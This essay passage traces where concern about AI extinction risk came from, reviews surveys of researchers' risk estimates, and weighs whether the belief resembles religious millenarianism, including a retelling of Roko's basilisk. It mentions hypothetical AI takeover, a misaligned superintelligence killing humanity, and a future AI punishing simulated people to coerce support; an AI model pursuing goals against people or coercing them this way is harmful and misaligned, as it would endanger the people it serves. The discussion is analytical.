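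The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in Science in 1960 that if people started a machine and could not interfere with it in time, they had better be sure that the purpose they had put into it was the one they really wanted. Draughts programs could already learn to beat the people who wrote them. Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known of these programs, replied in the same journal that machines have no will of their own and only carry out human intentions. People still argue about alignment in much the same terms.

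In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good said the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, though *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he added the condition that the machine stay controllable. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote about superhuman machines in *Omni* magazine in 1983. At a symposium in March 1993 he predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

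All four men were independent of the rationalist community, which did not yet exist. Yudkowsky was thirteen when Vinge gave his talk, and Farrell himself says that Vinge's ideas deeply affected Yudkowsky. Similarly, the philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account leaves out many strands in the history of AI that don't fit its narrative.

The early writers did not set out the whole AI-risk argument, however. Turing gave the danger a few sentences, and Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Yudkowsky also began as an optimist. In 2000 he wrote that the singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, was good and that people should help bring it about. Over the next few years he came to believe that a machine smarter than humans would be deadly unless its designers first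 solved the problem of its goals. He worked out this argument at greater length than anyone had before, but he did not originate the concern about AI risk.

Good's part of the argument has since become a subject of ordinary research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at frontier companies and universities, who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion could happen at all. It is unknown how many of them have ties to the rationalists.

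### Organisations and their funders

The premise is much stronger as a claim about organisations. Yudkowsky founded MIRI and LessWrong, and some of his early readers had money. Jaan Tallinn read his essays, met him in 2009, and later helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States. Tallinn also invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. He probably would not have done all of this if he had never come across Yudkowsky.

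DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Such introductions mattered because few people at the time would discuss building human-level AI (AGI). Sam Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", according to Fortune (2025). People were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start a company to build it. The field was so small that Yudkowsky could affect who met whom through his blog and his institute's conference.

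The best evidence for the premise is Altman's credit to Yudkowsky for interesting people in AGI and for the decision to start OpenAI. But people can be interested in building AGI without fearing it. In February 2015, ten months before he and his partners announced OpenAI, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as the best thing he had seen on the subject. Both acknowledgements may be accurate, because Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky. Together they suggest that OpenAI's founding depended partly on the community, through at least two people.

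Anthropic has closer links, mostly through effective altruism. Religion News Service reports that the company's early backers and many of its founders had ties to that movement. It names Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Torres calls Anthropic "essentially an EA company".

Karnofsky's history doesn't fit the story of a founder and his followers. In 2012 he posted a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute on LessWrong and advised donors not to fund it. He said in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy went on to become the field's largest funder. The community helped to persuade him, but it took years. A history of the organisations would be badly wrong if it left out Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Tallinn or Bostrom.

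### How the worry spread

Davis asked Metz why Yudkowsky had so much more effect on Silicon Valley than Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose bestselling books promised immortality and a merger with machines. Kurzweil was already famous, and his message sounds more like a religion. Davis doubts that Yudkowsky is much more charismatic. He thinks engineers took Yudkowsky seriously because the Sequences were written in the language of science and probability, which engineers already knew.

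Michael Vassar, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, gave Metz the less flattering explanation that demand for apocalyptic warnings grows faster than the credit people earn for correct predictions. In his view, Kurzweil's forecasts had come true, while Yudkowsky's reputation had risen without a similar record. Vassar and Davis were both speculating about a movement they belonged to or had helped to run. If Davis is right, Yudkowsky's readers might have accepted the same argument from any of the several other writers who put it in scientific terms.

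Bostrom is the most important of them, and he is partly dependent on the community. He and Yudkowsky both belonged to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. Bostrom published a paper on the arrival of superintelligence in 1998, before Yudkowsky had an institute, and his 2014 book develops Good's argument in detail while citing Yudkowsky on several points. The two influenced each other for so long that it is difficult to say whose influence was greater.

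Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, came to the subject through a doctorate on the mathematical definition of machine intelligence, which he finished in Switzerland in 2008. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, the rationalists' own forum, he ranked AI as the greatest risk to humanity this century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. He had his own technical reasons, but he also had ties to the rationalists through that interview and a talk at the Singularity Summit, so his concern, too, partly depends on their community.

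Stuart Russell owes them less. In the 1995 first edition of their textbook, which most AI students have used since, he and Peter Norvig already asked what would happen if the field succeeded. Later editions discuss Yudkowsky's proposals, but Russell usually presents the problem as Wiener did, as a machine that pursues a purpose its owners have stated badly. His remedy, a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour, grew out of technical work he had been doing since the 1990s.

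### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that made present AI systems possible. Both began warning in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. If they had learned this concern from Yudkowsky, the claim that it depends on one founder would hold even for the most eminent people who share it.

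Hinton left Google that spring to speak freely. He told Metz, who reported his departure for The New York Times, that he had thought machines were 30 to 50 years or more away from being smarter than people, and no longer thought so. In other interviews he explained that he had spent years assuming computer models would improve as they became more like brains. Large language models persuaded him that digital systems might already learn in a better way, because thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and then share all of it at once, which people cannot do. The models also seemed to hold far more knowledge than a person in far fewer connections.

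These reasons come from his own field, and one can check them without reading the Sequences. Hinton had also heard the community's argument long before. In 2015 he met Bostrom at the Royal Society in London and, The New Yorker reported, said there that he kept working on AI because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He thought then that human-level AI would not come before 2070. He had access to the community's argument for eight years before he became an activist, and he became one because the machines had changed. His reasons for changing his mind were independent of the community, although its members had promoted the idea he came to accept. He has not changed his mind since. Prospect reports that on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate of more than ten per cent "not unreasonable".

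Bengio's account is similar. He wrote in 2023 that he had known of the argument for years, partly from Russell's work, but had not taken it seriously enough. After trying ChatGPT, he reconsidered how soon human-level AI might arrive. He had previously thought it could take centuries, but in July 2023 he told a United States Senate committee that it might be only years or decades away. Bengio is partly dependent, since he turned to existing work on AI safety once he was worried. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy gave money to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025, but this was after he changed his mind, so it can't explain the change.

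A person's memory of why he changed his mind may be unreliable, and both men must have heard rationalist ideas by 2023. The Prospect essay objects more broadly that interviewers are too easily impressed by the people who build AI and too quick to treat critics such as the linguist Emily Bender as marginal. That is a good reason not to take Hinton's numbers on trust. But it doesn't support the claim that concern about AI risk depends on one founder, because the essay blames the technology industry's myths about its own genius and gives Yudkowsky only a small role.

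Hinton and Bengio also signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) stresses that many of the experts who signed were independent of industry. As a group, though, the signatories are still partly dependent on the rationalist community. A professor with no company shares may have been reading LessWrong for ten years, and the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that collected the signatures, had received money from Open Philanthropy.

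### Asking researchers who never signed anything

Surveys can reach people who have no public position on AI risk. The largest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that was once a project of MIRI. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About ten per cent replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them.

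Respondents to the survey estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the previous round, and the mean was 18 per cent. About a quarter put the chance at 25 per cent or more. These figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction alone, because the question also covered loss of power.

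A survey run by people from the AI safety world might attract respondents sympathetic to it. The survey's lead author responds to this concern in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using figures from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them were community members who gave high answers, removing them would lower the median only to the answer now at about the 45th percentile.

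The most useful figure is the median among people who had hardly considered the subject, or had at most discussed it a few times. It was 5 per cent, the same as for everyone. If concern had spread only from Yudkowsky and his readers, this group should have shown almost none. The figure is therefore decent evidence that a rationalist minority did not produce the result. It is weak evidence about AI itself, because these respondents had barely thought about the question and may have picked up their answers from a newspaper or a film.

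Nonresponse is the larger problem, since nine in ten researchers did not answer the latest round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined in 2023 because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many others declined for the same reason, the figures are too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question before the event began. The two questions were worded differently and the surveys were more than two years apart, so self-selection does not explain all of the gap between their results.

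A team at University College London drew nearly the opposite conclusion from a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Ananya Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that most of them do not appear to be concerned. Only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. AI Impacts, which was defending a rival survey, objects that only 4 per cent of the people invited took part.

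The results can be reconciled, because a researcher may think there is one chance in ten of a catastrophe and still name misinformation first when asked what worries her. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, against 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. On the pace of development, 34 per cent preferred faster progress and 34 per cent slower. Only 9 per cent wanted it much slower, the answer closest to Yudkowsky's demand for a halt, so most of these researchers have not adopted his programme, even if he has influenced them.

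*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from many countries, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. This result is harder to interpret because a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, far short of extinction, and the experts' connections to the rationalist community are unknown.

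### "Pacing the Frontier" and the laboratory staff

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", of July 2026, is the hardest case because many of its signatories work at AI companies, which hire safety researchers from training programmes and social circles where rationalists are common. A signatory may have taken the job because he already believed the AI-risk argument, or he may have arrived without strong views and become frightened by what he saw at work. His signature doesn't show which happened, but in the first case the letter partly repeats what the community had taught him.

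The same doubt applies to the interviews that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, released after Coxon's resignation. Twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic talked on camera about superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that safety teams are over-represented. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the twelve, has led Palisade.

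Individual histories can be mixed as well. Coxon's early contact with London rationalists didn't stop him from working on pretraining, so it can't fully explain his later alarm. For the letter as a whole, the degree of dependence is unknown. A researcher could reduce the uncertainty by asking the signatories when they first became worried, what they had read by then, and whether anything they saw inside a laboratory changed their estimate. Signatures from engineers who build the models and had no earlier contact with the community would be the most informative, since agreement among people who learned from the same source is weaker evidence.

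## Is the expectation of AI catastrophe a form of millenarianism?

A belief can have a religious form regardless of who first thought of it or how many researchers now share it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, describe an unusually clear case of millenarianism, the Panacea Society, a community in the English town of Bedford whose members were almost all wealthy single women and widows. They believed that Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012 after spending most of her life waiting for Jesus to return and live there forever with her and the other Panaceans.

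Kline's faith had a saviour, a chosen company and a promised happy ending. The AI-risk argument predicts a catastrophe, but it is less clear that it has any of these. The best-known scholarship on AI and the apocalypse began with studies of people who look forward to superhuman machines, so its conclusions don't automatically apply to people who dread them.

### Geraci and the optimists

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College, gave the comparison its usual name, "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci (2008) found three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought in popular science books about robots and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of purified bodies in which to live there.

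*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) sets out the parallel in more detail. In ancient texts such as 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation, good people suffer under the forces of evil, which God will soon defeat. In the books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, people suffer because they have bodies. They learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death.

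Moravec and Kurzweil imagine a heaven in cyberspace. They predict that people will upload their minds, copying them into machines, and live on as software. They also expect people to simulate the dead once there is enough computing power. Because both think a person is a pattern rather than a body, they regard a good enough simulation as a resurrection. They expect the machine minds to then spread through the universe and turn its matter into something that thinks.

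Geraci stresses that these authors consider the change both inevitable and morally good. The ancient writers based this confidence on God's plan, while Kurzweil bases it on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that orderly systems such as human culture grow exponentially. Kurzweil has described his own work as a "spiritual quest", so the religious reading has some basis in his own words.

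Geraci thinks Moravec and Kurzweil inherited the pattern from the religious culture around them, and that the resemblance is not a coincidence. He compares the West with Japan, where Shinto finds spiritual power in objects as well as in people. Shinto priests often performed rituals for the first industrial robots installed in Japanese factories. Popular Japanese books on robotics also don't promise escape from the body. The contrast suggests that religious surroundings affect the stories people tell about machines. But two cultures are a small sample, and Geraci acknowledges in *Engineering Prophecies* that Moravec also took ideas from science fiction.

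In his 2010 article, Geraci treated these promises as socially important whether or not they were plausible. He went further in *Engineering Prophecies*, written around 2018, where he said the religious connections "call into question the likelihood" of transcendent machines, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. He added that exponential growth can't continue indefinitely, that resources are limited, and that Moravec's future looked hardly closer than it had in the 1980s. These are objections to a technological forecast, and they don't depend on the comparison with religion. They are also aimed mostly at immortal robot minds, whereas a machine could kill everyone even if nobody had learned to upload a brain.

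### From salvation to extinction

Yudkowsky's prediction lacks most of what Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil. If a misaligned AI kills everyone, nobody enters a new world or gets a better body. The remaining element, an imminent end, appears in a good many secular forecasts as well as in religions.

Geraci and Robinson extend the discussion to extinction. They observe that many people now think about AI in terms of human extinction, since machines that think a thousand times faster than people could decide humanity's fate. They also explain that an apocalypse is properly a text in which God reveals something, but that the word has come to mean the end of the world from any cause. Their extension depends on this popular meaning, which also covers nuclear war. A critic who calls Yudkowsky's prediction religious in Geraci's original sense has to show that people who expect extinction have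 kept some of the older structure.

Syed Mustafa Ali, a lecturer in computing at the Open University, raises a different objection in *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which is that Geraci treats one people's religious history as everybody's. Geraci writes of "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks who "we" are. He points out that the people who write about AI in apocalyptic terms are mostly white, male and Western, and that they hope to leave behind the body, including the skin, a chief marker of race.

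Ali also says that Geraci neglects the role of Muslims in Christian ideas about the end of the world. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, whose prophecies influenced later millenarians, identified Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus held similar views and wanted to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. This history improves Geraci's account by showing that apocalyptic stories included political as well as theological enemies. Geraci and Robinson called the critique "powerful" and published it in their symposium. Geraci's later book on AI in India and the United States does discuss European contact with Muslims, according to ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*.

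Ali also suggests that talk of existential risk from AI is a strategy, "albeit perhaps merely rhetorical", for preserving white dominance as others challenge it. This claim is much harder to support. A group's make-up can explain which dangers it notices and whose interests it forgets, but a strategy requires either people who intend it or some mechanism by which the talk preserves anyone's power. Ali's evidence is mainly a long historical pattern that AI risk can be made to fit. His article does give a reason to ask whom futurists include when they speak for humanity.

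### The TESCREAL thesis

Torres and Gebru regard Kurzweil's optimism and Yudkowsky's pessimism as products of one movement, which they call TESCREAL. On that view, a religious reading of one would also apply to the other. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, and Torres calls their philosophy the backbone of the bundle. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect runaway technological progress to bring about the transhumanist future, and cosmists want to spread it across the universe. Longtermists hold that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

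Torres set out the thesis for general readers in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023). Torres argues that twentieth-century atheists missed the purpose and hope that religion provides, so they invented a substitute that promises eternal life, a heaven people build themselves and a god they program. Members who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection. As AGI seemed to come closer, some members began to fear that the god would turn out to be a demon. Torres therefore regards the doomers as people who still want the same paradise but fear losing it.

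The quotation that best supports this reading comes from Yudkowsky. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he replied that enough had to survive to reproduce and feed themselves, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He evidently still values the future that transhumanists hope for, and this affects how he compares catastrophes.

But he doesn't predict that future, and he thinks the likely course of events rules it out. The AI-risk argument doesn't depend on it either. Torres says that longtermists see the trillions of people who would never be born as the greatest tragedy of extinction, but someone who has never thought about space colonies can still object to the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

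Torres calls anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies a "TESCREAList". The label includes Yudkowsky, Altman, Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. This loose test works reasonably well for tracing who influenced whom, but it can't establish that these people share a creed, since someone can be linked to an ideology by arguing against it for years.

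Lazar, who complained to Religion News Service that the thesis leaves out strands of AI history, also called it "highly polemical". He said it had attracted little serious intellectual engagement because Gebru and Torres used social media to attack anyone who disagreed. Torres answered that the concept was relatively new and increasingly used. Torres also said that whether it is polemical was "in the eye of the beholder", and that a movement so powerful, dangerous and often racist was a good reason to be upset. This reply defends the thesis's tone and popularity but does not address Lazar's point about the missing history. Lazar's remark about social media is not an argument against the thesis either.

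Brennan makes a more substantial criticism of what they call the "TESCREAL bungle". They told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, whereas many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or build a Dyson sphere (a swarm of structures that captures a star's energy) full of immortal beings. People who disagree that much about the future can hardly be said to share a prophecy. But the Dyson sphere example also supports Torres's argument, perhaps more than Brennan intended. A community that talks about immortal superbeings living without scarcity has kept much of Moravec's heaven, even if many members doubt they will see it.

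The two also disagree about extinction. Torres says that transhumanists such as Yudkowsky favour it, because their best outcome replaces humans with something else. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Much of this disagreement is about personal identity, which facts about Silicon Valley can't settle. If a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality would still be Brennan, then humanity survives in a universe of uploaded people. Torres denies that the copy would be the same person, and so would consider humanity extinct in that universe.

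Brennan admits a family likeness, and remarks that Lutherans most hate a different kind of Lutheran. TESCREAL is useful as a rough family tree, and it links the fear of AI to older hopes more closely than Geraci's work does. But the shared ancestry doesn't turn a prediction of extinction into a promise of salvation.

### Which kind of millennialism?

Scholars of religion have more precise terms for this than "doomsday cult", though usage varies slightly. Thelot, following a standard handbook, uses "millenarianism" for a violent arrival of the new age and "millennialism" for a peaceful one, but many scholars use "millennialism" for both.

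In the 1990s the historian of religion Catherine Wessinger distinguished two types of millennialism. In catastrophic millennialism, believers think humanity is so corrupt that the old world has to be destroyed before a better one can begin. In progressive millennialism, people bring about the new age gradually by working according to a divine or superhuman plan. In her account, believers of both types expect collective salvation, and they may move from one outlook to the other as events encourage or frighten them.

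The folklorist Daniel Wojcik described another pattern, which he called avertive apocalypticism, in which believers expect a catastrophe but think people can prevent or postpone it if they act in time. One group he studied followed a Catholic visionary in Bayside, New York, who relayed warnings from the Virgin Mary about a world war and a fiery comet. Her followers believed that prayer and penance could hold off the punishment. Wojcik also noted that secular fears of the end, especially of nuclear war, usually lack the redemption that makes a religious apocalypse bearable.

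James Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist, applied types of millennialism to technology in 2008. He began with the Christian distinction between premillennialists, who expect Christ to return before the thousand years of peace and put little trust in human effort, and postmillennialists, who expect people to build God's kingdom before he returns. Hughes found both attitudes in responses to the Singularity and other technological threats. He warned that millennial hope can make people careless about danger and that millennial fear can make them fatalistic, but he thought such expectations could also motivate people to prevent a real disaster. Ali draws on Hughes to argue that people present AI as both a threat to existence and a way to reach abundance.

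Kurzweil is close to a progressive millennialist, and so was Yudkowsky in his early enthusiasm for the Singularity. Yudkowsky's present position doesn't fit catastrophic millennialism, which is what critics usually have in mind when they call him a doomsday prophet. Catastrophic millennialists can welcome the disaster because they believe it leads to a new world, whereas Yudkowsky thinks an AI catastrophe would end everything he cares about.

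Avertive apocalypticism fits Yudkowsky best. He says that catastrophe will follow if companies carry on as they are, and that governments can prevent it by banning the construction of superintelligence. But the fit is limited because his remedy is human. Believers at Bayside prayed to Mary and her son, who they thought had the power to withhold the comet, whereas Yudkowsky insists that "only law can prevent extinction" and wants governments to enforce it. If the label covers human remedies for human-made dangers, it also covers campaigners against nuclear weapons and epidemiologists who warn of the next pandemic. So although it describes his position correctly, it does not show that the position is religious.

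The wider community is harder to classify. Brennan's friends who expect either extinction or a Dyson sphere fit the ordinary definition of millenarianism, because they anticipate an imminent and total transformation of the world and disagree only about how it will turn out. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit close to the community, told The New York Times in 2025 that believing AI will either solve all problems or kill everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". People who take seriously the possibility that AI's future will be slow, disappointing or merely inconvenient do not fit this pattern, however worried they are.

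### Thelot's template and three catastrophes

Thelot offers a more detailed test, based on six stages that she says most millenarian scenarios follow: a soiled state of the world, a prophecy, a tribulation that usually leaves only the worthy, a moment of existential risk, a divine or supernatural intervention, and utopia. In her account of AI, the human condition is flawed, the prophecy is that technology will free people from their bodies, and the tribulation is job losses and upheaval. A misaligned superintelligence then threatens everyone, a technologist saves humanity by solving alignment, and an age of abundance follows.

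Everything in that sequence appears somewhere in writing about AI, but hardly anyone believes all of it. The prophecy and the utopia come mainly from optimists, while the existential risk comes from pessimists. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI stories the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary for the arrival of paradise". Yudkowsky rejects both claims, since he campaigns to prevent the cataclysm and expects no paradise after it.

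Her template also covers secular disasters, since she mentions an approaching asteroid as a possible existential risk and its last-minute diversion as a possible intervention. Comparing Yudkowsky's prediction with two dangers that nobody regards as matters of faith shows which stages of the template are distinctive.

| Stage | AI catastrophe, as Yudkowsky predicts it | Nuclear war | Large asteroid on a collision course |
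|---|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | Partly: reckless companies and weak governments | Partly: hostile states in an arms race | No |
| Prophecy | Yes: his books and essays | Yes: public warnings by scientists | Yes: a calculated orbit |
| Tribulation | Not needed: the end could come without warning | Sometimes: crises before the war | Not needed |
| Existential risk | Yes: extinction | Yes: deaths on a vast scale, perhaps extinction | Yes: perhaps extinction |
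| Intervention | By people: an enforced ban | By people: treaties and restraint | By people: deflection |
| Utopia | Possible but not promised | Possible but not promised | No |

The warning, the threat and the intervention fit all three cases, as long as the intervention can be carried out by people. Any account of a preventable disaster has these stages, because someone has to announce the danger, a great deal has to be at stake, and there has to be a way to prevent it. NASA tested an intervention against asteroids in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and changed its orbit. Finding these stages in the AI-risk argument therefore shows only that the argument is a warning.

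Respected intellectuals have also invoked paradise when warning of catastrophe. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others issued a manifesto against nuclear war, which told readers that they could choose between "a new Paradise" and "the risk of universal death". The signatories wanted to move people to act, and their religious phrasing had no bearing on how destructive a hydrogen bomb would be. A critic could fairly reply that physicists had already exploded such bombs, whereas no one has built a superintelligence. That difference is important, but it concerns the evidence for each danger, which the six stages don't measure.

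The AI-risk argument lacks an elect and an assured redemption, which gave religious apocalypses much of their appeal. In Thelot's template the tribulation filters out the unworthy, and in Revelation the faithful enter the new Jerusalem. A misaligned AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes would kill people who had agreed with him along with everyone else. If governments adopted the ban he advocates and it held, people would go on living in much the same world as before, and any better future would be theirs to build.

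Thelot does find an elect in AI. She asks who gets to be saved, and argues that uploading and escape to other planets are plans for those rich enough to afford them. She is criticising the optimists' future, and names Altman, Musk, Bostrom and Kurzweil as its architects. A weaker version of the idea applies to the rationalists. In Brennan's account, newcomers long to join the few people capable of saving the world, who form an elect of rescuers. That role can be flattering enough to distort someone's judgement, but volunteer firefighters have it too, and it doesn't promise salvation to those who hold it.

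Thelot infers from the parallels that policymakers should pay the warnings less attention. The template can't support that conclusion by itself, because a real asteroid also scores three out of six on it.

### Roko's basilisk

Judgement and damnation do appear in one rationalist story, and it is the thought experiment that Yudkowsky banned from LessWrong. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010. (Epstein's retelling gives 2011.)

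Roko started from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each know that the other reasons exactly as they do. Each can then treat their own choice as settling what both will do, so they can cooperate without communicating. Roko asked whether the same reasoning could connect people alive now with an AI that does not exist yet. An otherwise benevolent superintelligence would want to have been built sooner, because people die every day it is delayed. It cannot change the past, but if people today can predict that it will punish anyone who knew of it and failed to help, the prediction might frighten them into helping. It could carry out the punishment on simulated copies of them. People who had never heard the idea would be safe, so the danger came from reading the post. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills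 whoever looks at it.

According to a 2015 account by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Roko meant the basilisk as an argument against building the kind of AI it describes. Later retellings often present it as something the rationalists believe in. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years, and the ban made the post famous. Yudkowsky did not accept the argument. He said the AI, once it existed, would have no reason to carry out the punishment, and that such a threat would work only if people knew far more about the future AI than they do. He also said he feared some other version might succeed, and that he didn't want readers to obsess over the idea.

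Roko's basilisk clearly resembles Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, because they would give up little by believing and risk hell by not believing. The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux* compares the two and quotes the anthropologist Beth Singler, who calls the basilisk "an example of implicit religion", meaning a commitment that takes a religious form in a secular setting. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018), Singler argued at length that the thought experiment drew on older religious arguments, and that expecting the Singularity to be a being with intentions is itself implicitly religious. She found it interesting that such ideas had arisen among people who derided religion and wanted to perfect human reason.

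Singler studied LessWrong mostly by reading it without taking part. In work published in 2019, she compared the forum, as an example of existential despair, with a hopeful transhumanist conference in Britain, and found anxiety behind both. She suggested that AI disturbs people because they sense a mind where they don't expect one. She also argued that prophecy often combines a moral comment with a call to act, as much of Yudkowsky's writing does. She cites a 2016 community survey in which 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views but only 30 per cent came from non-religious families, so many of them would have known the older religious stories. Some members had noticed the resemblance and said they first met the idea of the basilisk in Sunday school.

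Critics use her study to support broader claims than she makes. She doesn't call LessWrong a cult, and she says that asking only whether a prophecy comes true would miss its moral and social meaning. Her study is hard to generalise from mainly because its chief example from LessWrong is the basilisk. Unlike the basilisk, the machine in the AI-risk argument has no interest in what anyone believes and punishes no one. The argument also differs from Pascal's wager, which is meant to hold however small the chance that God exists. Supporters of the AI-risk argument claim that the chance of disaster is large, and they would have to give the argument up if that chance turned out to be negligible.

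Epstein goes further than Singler and presents the basilisk as a larger and more influential "belief community" than Way of the Future, the church for worshipping AI that the former Google engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the tax authorities. But Levandowski later said that a couple of thousand people were joining him, whereas the basilisk never had a church, a creed or a leader, and the founder of the forum where it appeared tried to get rid of it. Epstein allows that many people who imagine such scenarios may not be serious.

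Nobody knows how many readers Roko's post frightened. The post mentioned someone who had had nightmares, and Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the idea had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". Singler describes uproar and anxiety on the forum. Gwern Branwen, a long-standing member, said that only a few users seemed to take the idea very seriously, and that outsiders who confidently described the victims never seemed to know any. These statements can all be true if a handful of people were badly upset while many more argued about Yudkowsky's ban on discussing the idea. The ban also made it harder to find out how many people were upset.

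At least one person did develop a related fear years later. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, the central figure in the violent offshoot, had written on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her "until the end of the universe" if she kept trying to save the world. She feared punishment for opposing unfriendly AIs, whereas Roko had imagined a benevolent machine that punished people for not helping it.

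## Does the community behave like a new religious movement?

LaSota spent several years around the rationalists' institutions before she broke with them. Most LessWrong readers never have any contact with those institutions. Sociologists who study new religious movements can describe both kinds of people by looking at how they join, what the group asks of them, how far its way of life differs from its neighbours', and what people lose by leaving. None of this requires belief in God, so the same approach also works for a community of mostly atheists.

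### How people join

In the early 1960s John Lofland and Rodney Stark, two graduate students at Berkeley, followed a handful of missionaries who had come to the Bay Area to announce that the present world was about to end. The missionaries belonged to an early American branch of the Unification Church, whose members the press later called Moonies. Lofland's book about the group, *Doomsday Cult* (1966), helped to popularise the phrase Sankar now applies to AI researchers. Lofland and Stark's 1965 article, "Becoming a World-Saver", is still a common starting point for research on conversion.

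Lofland and Stark listed seven conditions for conversion. A future convert suffers from lasting and acute strain, tends to look for religious answers instead of political or psychiatric ones, and comes to think of himself as a seeker. He meets the group at a turning point, perhaps after losing a job or leaving college. He forms a close bond with a member, and he has few friends or relatives outside the group who might talk him out of joining. People who met these six conditions might profess the belief, but Lofland and Stark called them only "verbal converts". To become "total converts", who would work for the cause, they also needed intensive daily contact with members, which usually meant moving in with them.

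Mike Blume, whom Brennan interviewed, met most of these conditions. He was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he found the rationalists and moved into Benton House, their first group house, which existed to recruit talented young people. On mornings when he didn't want to get up, he told himself that the whole future of the universe depended on his learning to program. Today he works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health charities. He says the house greatly improved his mood and his ability to get things done, though he doubts that anyone could live with that intensity for long. Lofland and Stark's conditions therefore help explain why somebody joins a group, but not whether joining does any harm.

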